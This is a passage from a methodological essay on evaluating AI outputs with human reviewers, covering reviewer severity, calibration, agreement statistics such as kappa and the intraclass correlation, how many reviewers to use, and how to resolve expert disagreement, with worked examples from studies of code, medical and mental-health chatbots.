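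There is some reason to suspect the second problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if the code came from AI, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers were not told which changes came from AI, but METR concedes that they may have recognised AI code by its style, or remembered human changes that their own project had adopted. Either would make the adjusted AI score too low. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes.

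The control items were all good, so METR could not use them to measure how often maintainers accept bad work. But METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of them. That suggests maintainers seldom accept code that is plainly broken, though they may miss subtler faults more often. The result is also relevant to METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. OpenAI has warned that such tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR's results barely changed when it corrected for the one case in 27, but the 31 changes were not a random sample.

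METR adds several caveats. The AI models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise after feedback, so the study does not compare the two on equal terms. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems the maintainers raised. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

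METR also tested whether maintainers became harsher after seeing several solutions to the same problem, and found no evidence that they did. But the test could have missed a moderate drift, because the 95% interval for the change in acceptance rate per round of review runs from about -6 to +9 percentage points.

Control items are less informative about individual reviewers. Forty-seven items split among four people is about 12 each, and a reviewer's acceptance rate on 12 items has a margin of error of about 26 points. Twelve items are still enough to catch someone who accepts everything. Organisers should decide in advance what will disqualify a reviewer, so they aren't tempted to remove people whose verdicts they dislike. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team managed the 46 reviewers and could exclude someone only on grounds such as failed attention checks. It excluded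 one person. The paper also reports the result with that person's reviews included, which changed its main measure from 72.4% to 72.3%.

### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

METR's gap was 18 points for one project, scikit-learn, and 43 points for another, pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap could mean that the AI models did worse on that project or that the maintainer was stricter than the others. Scores from grant panels are ambiguous in the same way. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* found that a European mathematics panel seemed more reluctant than other panels to give high scores, which makes it unwise to compare scores across subjects.

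Severity is a reviewer's steady tendency to score lower than others on the same outputs. The simplest correction uses outputs that everyone has scored. Suppose three lawyers each score the same three memos out of ten:

| Lawyer | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 | Average | Deviation from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

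The organiser then subtracts each lawyer's deviation from that lawyer's other scores. If Ana gives a new memo a 7 and Ben gives a different one a 6, the corrected scores are 6 and 7, so the memo Ben scored ranks higher.

Three shared memos are too few in practice, because the random error in each score also affects the deviation. Subtracting the deviation can also push scores near the ends of the scale outside it. For example, if Ben gives a memo 10, the correction makes it 11.

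The many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, handles this better. Instead of correcting the score, it predicts the odds that a reviewer will give one score and not the score just below it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*

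Here *θ* is the quality of the output, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, *ρ* is the reviewer's severity and *τ* is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*. Suppose a memo has *θ* = 1, and *δ* and *τ* are zero. If Ana's severity is −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so her odds of giving the higher of the two scores are *e*^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If Ben's severity is +1, the right-hand side is zero and his probability is 50%. A high score from Ben is therefore stronger evidence of quality than the same score from Ana.

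A computer estimates all these values together from the scores. Ana and Ben don't need to have scored the same memos, as long as each of them shares some with Cara. If their batches were separate and had no such link, the model could not separate their severity from the quality of their memos. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, each reviewer also has their own values of *τ*, which show who avoids the top and bottom of the scale.

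They applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on four criteria. On raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The change in ranking is a reason to check for severity, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is right. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a strict rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. It is therefore surprising that correcting for severity made so much difference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the model separately for each system because a joint model did not work, and scores from separate fits may not share a zero point. They call their results a proof of concept.

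*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition expects data to fit the model, so an analyst has to check the fit before trusting the corrected scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the model to human and AI raters separately and checked how far its predictions missed the actual ratings and whether raters had used all five points of the scale. Common versions of the model assume that a reviewer's severity is unrelated to the order in which they see the outputs (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026), so these versions will miss a lawyer who grows stricter through the week.

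The model also measures each lawyer's severity relative to the average lawyer, so if all the lawyers are too lenient, only control items can expose the problem. To compare AI systems, it is often easier to give every reviewer the same number of outputs from each system, on the same tasks, so that a reviewer's severity affects every system equally.

### Testing how well reviewers know what they know

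An organiser can ask reviewers to estimate the probability that each of their verdicts is right. Confidence calibration is how closely those estimates match how often the verdicts are right. If a reviewer is well calibrated, the organiser can send only her uncertain verdicts to a second reviewer.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how close reviewers' stated probabilities are to the outcomes on items with known answers. Each verdict has a probability *p*, the reviewer's stated chance that it is right, and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better.

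Suppose a lawyer says she is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts on control memos, and seven turn out to be right. Her score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10, or 0.25. Someone who tossed a coin and claimed 50% confidence each time would also score 0.25. If the lawyer had said 70%, the same verdicts would have scored 0.21, so overconfidence made her score 0.04 worse. But ten items are not enough to prove that she is overconfident, because a lawyer who is right 90% of the time would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

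Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that uses questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each expert's estimates of unknown quantities. For example, an organiser might ask lawyers what percentage of a system's memos omit an important provision. Each lawyer gives three figures, which she thinks the true percentage has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. She does the same for questions whose answers the organiser already knows, perhaps from earlier batches of memos that a team checked line by line.

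Each lawyer's three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over 20 known questions, a well-calibrated lawyer should find about one true answer in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Cooke's method measures the mismatch as

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers in each range and *pᵢ* is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

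A lawyer has a calibration score of about 0.83 if the true answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 across the four intervals. One who gives far too narrow ranges, so that the answers fall 6, 4, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00001. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the lawyer's ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

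The method is attractive because the second lawyer would have almost no influence on the final estimate, however senior she was. But the organiser needs perhaps 10 to 20 questions with known answers that resemble the real one, and the weighting may reduce the group's estimate to one lawyer's opinion. The method also does not apply directly to verdicts such as accept or reject.

Cooke's method has a track record mainly in risk assessment, in areas such as nuclear safety, and has yet to be shown useful for reviewing AI outputs. Reviews of AI work sometimes collect confidence ratings. METR asked its maintainers to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10, but its report does not compare these ratings with their accuracy. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists judged whether each of 60 research abstracts came from a person or an AI model and rated their confidence from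 1 to 5. Because the true source was known, this kind of design can be used to check whether confident reviewers are right more often. However, a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score unless someone decides what probability it represents. Spotting AI writing is also a different skill from judging its quality.

An organiser who wants to use reviewers' confidence should therefore ask for it as a percentage from the start and include enough good and bad control items to test those percentages. Until the results come in, the organiser can reasonably use confidence to choose which memos need a second look, but has little reason to let a more confident reviewer outvote a colleague.

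## Measuring how far reviewers agree

Suppose two lawyers separately mark 100 memos as pass or fail and give the same verdict on 90 of them. If nearly all the memos pass, two people who hadn't read them could agree almost as often. Most measures of agreement therefore compare the reviewers' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, makes this comparison for two reviewers:

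kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers pass | 85 | 45 |
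| Both lawyers fail | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree, split evenly | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In batch 1, each lawyer passes 90 memos. By chance, both would pass a memo 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time, so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In batch 2, each passes 50 memos, so expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

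The same two lawyers could have produced both sets of figures. If each is right 95% of the time, independently of the other, they would produce almost exactly the first set when 95 of the 100 memos are good, and the second when 50 are. Kappa therefore depends on the batch as well as the reviewers, and comparing kappas from batches with different shares of good work can mislead. The low kappa in batch 1 is still informative, because half of the memos that either lawyer fails there would be good, compared with one in 20 in batch 2.

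*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a set of 47 questions on women's health, reports an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 91.7% of the time on equity, which covers bias and patients' social circumstances, but kappa was only 0.153. They agreed less often, 85.7% of the time, on whether answers followed instructions, yet kappa was 0.641.

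Rearranging the formula gives an expected agreement on equity of about 90%. If there were only two verdicts and both graders gave the rarer one equally often, then out of 100 answers, both gave it to about one, and only one grader gave it to about eight others. The graders rarely agreed on which answers were the exceptions. Maurya and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to this imbalance and partly to criteria that are hard to apply consistently.

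Kappa also depends on how many categories reviewers choose from. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.68 when they judged 25 outputs as yes or no, and 0.54 on a five-level scale.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Suitable for | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, categories with no order | Any difference, all equally |
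| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, ordered ratings | Any difference, with larger gaps counting more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, including when some ratings are missing | Differences weighted to suit the scale, including steady differences in strictness |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Variation that does not come from the outputs; some versions ignore strictness |

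Weighted kappa suits scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose two lawyers sort 100 memos into "unusable", "needs work" and "ready", each use the labels 30, 40 and 30 times, and agree on 68 memos. Ordinary kappa is 0.52 regardless of how far apart their labels are on the other 32. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. Weighted kappa is then 0.73 if all 32 disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and −0.07 if they are all between "unusable" and "ready".

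Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which can matter when some are larger than others. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of chatbot conversations. In 27.5% of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm". In another 22.3%, one chose "Best Practice" and the other "Suboptimal".

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The analyst calculates expected disagreement by pooling all the ratings, regardless of who gave them, and pairing them at random. Alpha works when different reviewers have rated different outputs, whereas Fleiss's kappa, another measure for several reviewers, normally needs the same number of ratings for every output. In Jha and colleagues' study, some of the chatbot's answers had one rating and others had two or three,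 so they instead calculated weighted kappa for each pair of experts and averaged the results, giving more weight to pairs that had rated more answers in common.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. The "consistency" version ignores steady differences in reviewers' strictness, and the "absolute agreement" version counts them as error. In the earlier example, Ana scored the three memos 8, 7 and 6, Ben scored them 6, 5 and 4, and Cara scored them 7, 6 and 5. The gaps between memos are the same for all three reviewers, so their consistency is 1. Their absolute agreement is only 0.5, and alpha, using squared differences, is 0.33. Consistency is appropriate if everyone scores every memo and only the order matters. If one lawyer's score decides whether a memo goes out, the organiser needs absolute agreement.

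The labels researchers give these numbers are conventions, and they conflict. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, call an ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist "poor". Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, call 0.272 for a single diabetes clinician "fair". Maurya and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.238 as "moderate". A more useful guide is how large an error the decision can tolerate. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, a reliability of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 0.45 points (√(1 − 0.8)), which may be small enough for spotting a trend but too large for deciding whether a memo near the pass mark should pass.

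### How many reviewers to average

If a single reviewer has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the psychiatrists, *r* is 0.269, so the formula gives 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, for three of them. This matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three raters.

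To find how many reviewers a target reliability *R* requires, rearrange the formula:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists (10.9 before rounding up). *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, used the same formula to decide how many crowd workers should rate each picture. Its target was a reliability of 0.75. Raters in an earlier collection of human drawings had a reliability of 0.39, so the formula gives five raters per picture.

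An organiser can estimate *r* from a pilot, but only roughly. Even with three ratings for each of 288 answers, Guo and colleagues' estimate of 0.272 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.193 to 0.342. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes eight clinicians if *r* is 0.342 and 17 if it is 0.193.

A report can also easily quote the reliability of an average over more raters than actually scored each item. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts rate 18 simulated sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. On four of the five scales, single experts had reliabilities of 0.20 to 0.26, and the published figures for averaged ratings are 0.79 to 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula gives those higher values for 15 raters, but only eight to ten experts rated each session. For nine raters, the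 formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their figures for averaged ratings do not directly estimate the reliability of each session's mean score.

Single-expert reliability was 0.03 on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor responded when a client argued against changing. The AI clients rarely argued this way, so the sessions differed little on this scale and almost all the variation in scores came from the raters. Before blaming reviewers for low reliability, an organiser should check whether the outputs differ in the quality the reviewers are judging.

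Reliable averages can still be invalid, because the formula counts everything the reviewers share as quality. Suppose true quality accounts for 15% of the variation in single scores, a shared liking for long memos for 12%, and random error for 73%, with quality unrelated to length. Single-reviewer reliability is then 0.27, and 11 reviewers raise it to 0.80. The correlation between the average score and true quality rises from 0.39 with one reviewer to 0.67 with 11, but cannot pass 0.75 however many reviewers the organiser adds. The reliability figure does not show this limit, because it keeps rising towards 1.

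### Planning which outputs to share

Agreement can be measured only on outputs that at least two reviewers have rated. Jha and colleagues had all three experts rate 18 of their 59 answers, two experts rate 25, and one expert rate 16. This took 120 ratings instead of the 177 needed for every expert to rate every answer, but the three pairs of experts shared only 39, 22 and 18 answers. For medical correctness, weighted kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the pairs, and with so few shared answers, much of that spread could be due to chance.

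The number of outputs to share depends on how common each verdict is. For the batches of 100 memos above, the approximate 95% interval for kappa is 0.12 to 0.77 in batch 1 and 0.68 to 0.92 in batch 2. When failures are rare, even 100 shared memos give only a rough estimate of agreement, and halving the width of the interval would take about 400.

Suppose four lawyers have 400 memos to review. Having two lawyers read each memo would take 800 readings, while having two read a random quarter of the memos and one read each of the rest would take 500. The organiser should rotate the pairs so that each of the six possible pairs shares 16 or 17 memos. This overlap also links the lawyers' ratings, so the organiser can estimate how severe each lawyer is. The lawyers should not know which memos are shared, because they might read those more carefully.

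The shared memos must be a random sample. If reviewers send only doubtful memos for a second opinion, agreement will look worse than it is overall. Second opinions on doubtful memos are still worth having, but the organiser should leave them out of the agreement figures.

Repeat reviews of a random quarter of the memos are enough to measure agreement, but they don't improve the verdicts on the rest. If each memo's verdict matters on its own, every memo needs as many reviewers as the Spearman-Brown formula suggests, or as many as the budget allows. To compare systems, it is usually better to have reviewers read new outputs than to give the same outputs a second reading, provided that enough different people take part.

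### When the same few people review everything

If three lawyers each compare two systems' memos on 100 tasks, they produce 300 comparisons, but these are not 300 independent opinions. When one lawyer dislikes a system's style, that dislike affects all 100 of her comparisons.

Let *s* be how much reviewers typically differ in the gap they see between the systems, and *e* the random variation in a single comparison. With *k* reviewers and *n* tasks, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

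√(*s*²/*k* + *e*²/(*nk*))

If *s* is 0.5 points and *e* is 1.5, the standard error for three lawyers and 100 tasks is 0.30 points. Treating the 300 comparisons as independent would give 0.09. Doubling the number of lawyers cuts the standard error from 0.30 to 0.21, while doubling the number of tasks barely changes it.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to measure how accounting for repeated ratings by the same people changes results. They simulated a comparison between two models, one deliberately made worse, using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored the fact that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045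 when they accounted for it. In a collection of social media comments that people had rated in batches, a similar correction raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

The method is simple enough for most organisers to copy. An organiser draws a new set of tasks at random from the original tasks, allowing repeats, and a new set of reviewers in the same way. The organiser then calculates the gap between the systems from those tasks and reviewers, and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the confidence interval.

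Resampling reviewers is a crude method when there are only three or four, because it cannot reveal opinions that none of them holds. Showing each reviewer's result separately then helps. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports separate results for its four raters. All four scored the AI's consultations higher, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. When the researchers left out each rater in turn, the average gap stayed between 1.10 and 1.60.

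The direction of that result clearly doesn't depend on one person, though its size varies a good deal between raters. The paper also reports that the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, but that calculation treats the pairs as independent. If experts were evenly split between the AI and the humans, four chosen at random would all favour the AI one time in 16, so the study's strong evidence about these four raters is much weaker evidence about audiology experts in general.

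Estimated rates of rare faults also need an interval. Jha and colleagues found no serious safety problems in their 59 answers, but the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 6.1%.

### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

Reviewers who disagree about single outputs can still compare systems reliably, because random errors largely cancel over many outputs. Guo and colleagues had six senior British diabetes clinicians rate 144 answers from a chatbot and 144 from clinicians, with three raters per answer. Despite the single-rater reliability of 0.272, the chatbot scored 0.78 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.87. If a single rating has a random error of about one point, it is too imprecise to separate a 3.6 from a 4.4 reliably, but the average of each group's 432 ratings has a random error of about 0.05.

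Much of the agreement among the six clinician raters was about the difference between the chatbot's answers and the clinicians' answers. Single-rater reliability was 0.154 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers alone. For clinical accuracy across all the answers, it was 0.087. A hospital could use these ratings as evidence that the panel preferred the chatbot, but not to decide which answers were accurate enough to send. The interval may also be too narrow for conclusions about other clinicians, because the statistical model accounted for differences in the raters' strictness but not in how strongly they preferred the chatbot.

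The two AI graders in *WHBench* show the same pattern. They agreed only 51.6% of the time on whether an answer was correct, partially correct or incorrect. But when Maurya and colleagues averaged each model's scores over about 141 answers, the two graders' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.916.

A high rank correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely, and these models' average scores ranged from 35% to 72%. It gives little information about the order of models with similar scores. The models in second and third place scored 67.1% and 66.8%, with confidence intervals about five points wide. These two models were also the graders. If they shared a bias, such as a preference for answers like their own, they could have agreed on a wrong ranking.

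### What to disclose

A report of a review should give readers enough detail to judge the agreement figures for themselves:

- The number of reviewers, their qualifications and any stake in the result. Kiuchi and colleagues, for instance, disclose that some of their raters were co-authors.
- How many outputs each person reviewed, how many reviewers saw each output, and how the organiser chose the shared ones.
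- Whether the figures come from independent verdicts, before any discussion.
- How often reviewers gave each verdict, alongside the raw agreement, so that readers can see whether one verdict dominates.
- The exact measure, including any weights, whether strictness counts as error, and whether the figure is for one reviewer or an average of a stated number.
- Agreement on each criterion. Guo and colleagues' overall figure of 0.272 would have hidden the 0.087 for clinical accuracy.
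- Confidence intervals that allow for the same people having reviewed many outputs, and each reviewer's result if there are only a few.
- Any reviewers or ratings that the organiser excluded, and why.

If confidentiality allows, the organiser should also publish the individual ratings, with a code in place of each reviewer's name. Pandita and colleagues point out that many datasets lack such codes, so nobody can check how much a result depends on one reviewer.

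## Deciding what to do when experts disagree

A low agreement figure shows that the lawyers disagree about the change-of-control memos, but not why. The reason matters because a remedy for careless mistakes can do harm when two competent people hold different standards.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose one lawyer passes a memo and another fails it. The organiser can often find out why by asking each of them separately which passage they based their verdict on and how they applied the criterion to it.

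| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer who looks at the passage again changes the verdict at once | Correct the verdict |
| Unclear rubric | Both cite the same passage but read the criterion differently | Rewrite the criterion and re-mark earlier outputs |
| Missing information | Each verdict rests on a different assumption about the case | Supply the fact, or tell reviewers what to assume |
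| Different professional standards | They agree on the facts and the wording but not on how much the fault matters | Decide whose standard applies, or report the result under each |

Slips are common even in published data. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases in which an AI model had apparently misclassified an argument. The human annotators had made the mistake in 10 of 35 cases for one model and 13 of 31 for another. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settled disputes over whether summaries contained invented information. When two AI models agreed against the original human label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. Some of the overturned labels may not have been slips, because the adjudicators tended to fault a summary at any hint of inconsistency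 and the original annotators may have been more lenient.

An unclear rubric tends to cause the same dispute repeatedly. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) had three people sort papers by the aspects of argument quality they covered. The three kept disagreeing about fallacies, because an error in reasoning can affect every aspect of quality, so the team refined the guidelines.

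The best evidence on missing information comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, which covers 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For some of the questions, physicians had separately recorded the type of uncertainty involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians may find it easier to agree that a response should admit medical uncertainty than to agree on a response when each has to guess what the patient left out.

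These categories still explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall leniency account for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, although that figure would miss a standard that a physician applies only to certain cases. The study also cannot isolate slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. It cites research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An organiser should therefore check whether reviewers give the same verdict when they grade a case twice before concluding that they hold different philosophies.

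### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues argue that experts' standards can differ too deeply to average. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected a response to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists each independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

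Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response conveys the AI's role and limits) to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or delusions, or support suicide or self-harm. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three for suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 2 would give 0.89. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two topics is 0.02 to 0.26 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed more on the more dangerous topic, but perhaps not by much.

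In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Rater C about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most clearly about boundaries, where Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). Rater C gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

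Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging experts' ratings erases coherent professional standards. If Rater A gives a response 4 and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score that neither of them believes is right. In the study's rubric, a 3 on boundaries means that the response has a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor", which the response may not contain. The researchers also doubt that adjudication would help, because it would force one expert to abandon a defensible philosophy, and they argue that longer calibration might only teach the experts to conform.

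### How much of the disagreement is about standards

The study had three raters, so each "framework" is one person's views. The study cannot show whether a concern for culture leads psychiatrists to demand explicit disclaimers or whether Rater C happens to hold both views. It also cannot show how common the demand is, since one rater in three is compatible with almost any share of psychiatrists making it. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

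The very low reliability for boundaries is partly a mechanical effect of one rater's scores. The measure is roughly

average covariance between pairs of raters / (average variance of each rater's scores + variance of the raters' means)

Covariance measures how far two raters' scores rise and fall together. Rater C's scores barely varied, so their covariance with the other raters' scores was small, which keeps the numerator small. Rater C's mean score was also far below the others (2.13, compared with 3.82 and 3.54), which makes the denominator large.

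A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.5 for Rater A's scores, 0.2 for Rater C's and 0.82 for the three means. If Rater B's scores also have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 with Rater A's, and Rater C's are unrelated to either, the covariance is 0.3 for A and B and zero for the other two pairs, an average of 0.1. Reliability for the three is then 0.1/(0.4 + 0.82), or 0.08, close to the published 0.087. For A and B alone it would be 0.56. Other combinations could produce the same result for the three, so the published figure is consistent with good agreement between A and B but does not prove it.

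Two other statistics in the study are weaker evidence than they seem. Krippendorff's alpha can be negative even when raters rank responses identically. If one rater gives four responses 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 2 and 3, alpha (with squared differences) is −0.47, because the gap between the raters is larger than the differences between the responses. Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries to mean that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but a consistent gap between raters could also make it negative. They also stress that Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A rated 4. Since Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, about 157 would be expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

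The rubric also conflicts with Jafari and colleagues' description of Rater C as the most worried about harm. Rater C gave the highest average scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, which they took to mean that Rater C saw more danger, but a 5 in the printed rubric means no foreseeable harm. Unless Rater C read the scales backwards, Rater C thought the responses were safer than the other raters did.

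This does not explain all the disagreement. The raters' mean correctness scores differed by at most half a point, yet reliability was only 0.204.

The wording of the boundaries scale accounts for much of the conflict between A and C. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer", along with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 means a clear statement of the AI's role, along with a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Rater C seems to have gone by the half about disclaimers and Rater A by the half about professional care. An organiser could replace the scale with yes-or-no criteria:

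- The response states explicitly that the user is talking to an AI.
- It recommends professional care when the user's situation warrants it.
- It avoids diagnosing the user or prescribing treatment.

All three psychiatrists would probably give the same answer to the first criterion on almost every response, however important they thought it was. They would still disagree about how many points it deserves, but an organiser can work out when that matters. Suppose one system always states that it is an AI and recommends care in 70% of the cases that need it, while another never says so but recommends care in 90%. If the statement has weight *w* and the recommendation 1 − *w*, the first system wins when

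*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) > 0.9(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* exceeds about 17%. Two psychiatrists who would give the statement 30% and 60% of the weight disagree about its importance but not about which system is better.

Clinicians can agree on the safety of chatbots' responses to people at risk of suicide when a rubric sets out in advance how serious particular failings are. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, each of 90 simulated conversations went to three of six clinicians, who rated five aspects of safety with a 30-item form. The rubric rates failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 verdicts, and alpha was 0.77.

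The comparison with Jafari and colleagues' study is imperfect. These clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Conversations without any sign of risk were also automatically rated "not relevant" on most aspects, which makes agreement easier. Anyone borrowing the rubric should use the detailed items, because the summary in *VERA-MH* (2026) combines questions that the detailed form separates, such as whether the chatbot mentions AI's limitations and whether it avoids fuelling harmful behaviour.

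Yes-or-no criteria have a drawback too, because they can hide differences in severity. Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) concede this in *RubRIX*, which used 29 yes-or-no questions to find risks in AI responses to family caregivers. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that experts can hold incompatible standards and that an average can misdescribe an output. But their result on boundaries does not show that the conflict was irreconcilable, because a clearer rubric might have reduced it to a disagreement about one weight.

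### Averaging, voting and adjudication

Averaging works well when reviewers' errors are random, but when reviewers apply different standards, its effect depends on how the organiser uses the average. Rater C gave nearly every response a 2 on boundaries, which lowers every model's average by about the same amount. A ranking based on the averages would therefore mostly follow Raters A and B. But if responses needed an average of 3.5 to pass, scores of 4, 4 and 2 would fail, so Rater C's standard could decide the result.

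A majority vote at least produces a verdict that someone gave. In the suicide-risk study, 113 verdicts split two to one. Each group of three included one doctoral-level psychologist, who dissented in only seven of those splits. If each clinician had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so in about 38. The majority verdict was therefore nearly always the psychologist's. Voting is less useful when there are only two reviewers, as in 94% of the HealthBench cases, because every disagreement is a tie. A vote also discards a lone warning, even if the dissenter is the only reviewer who opened the annex.

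Adjudication costs more but can reveal the cause of a disagreement. The adjudicator should see both verdicts and the reasons for them, but not the reviewers' names, and record which of the four causes applies. If she repeatedly has to decide whether a passing mention of the waiver is enough, the rubric needs a new sentence that settles the question.

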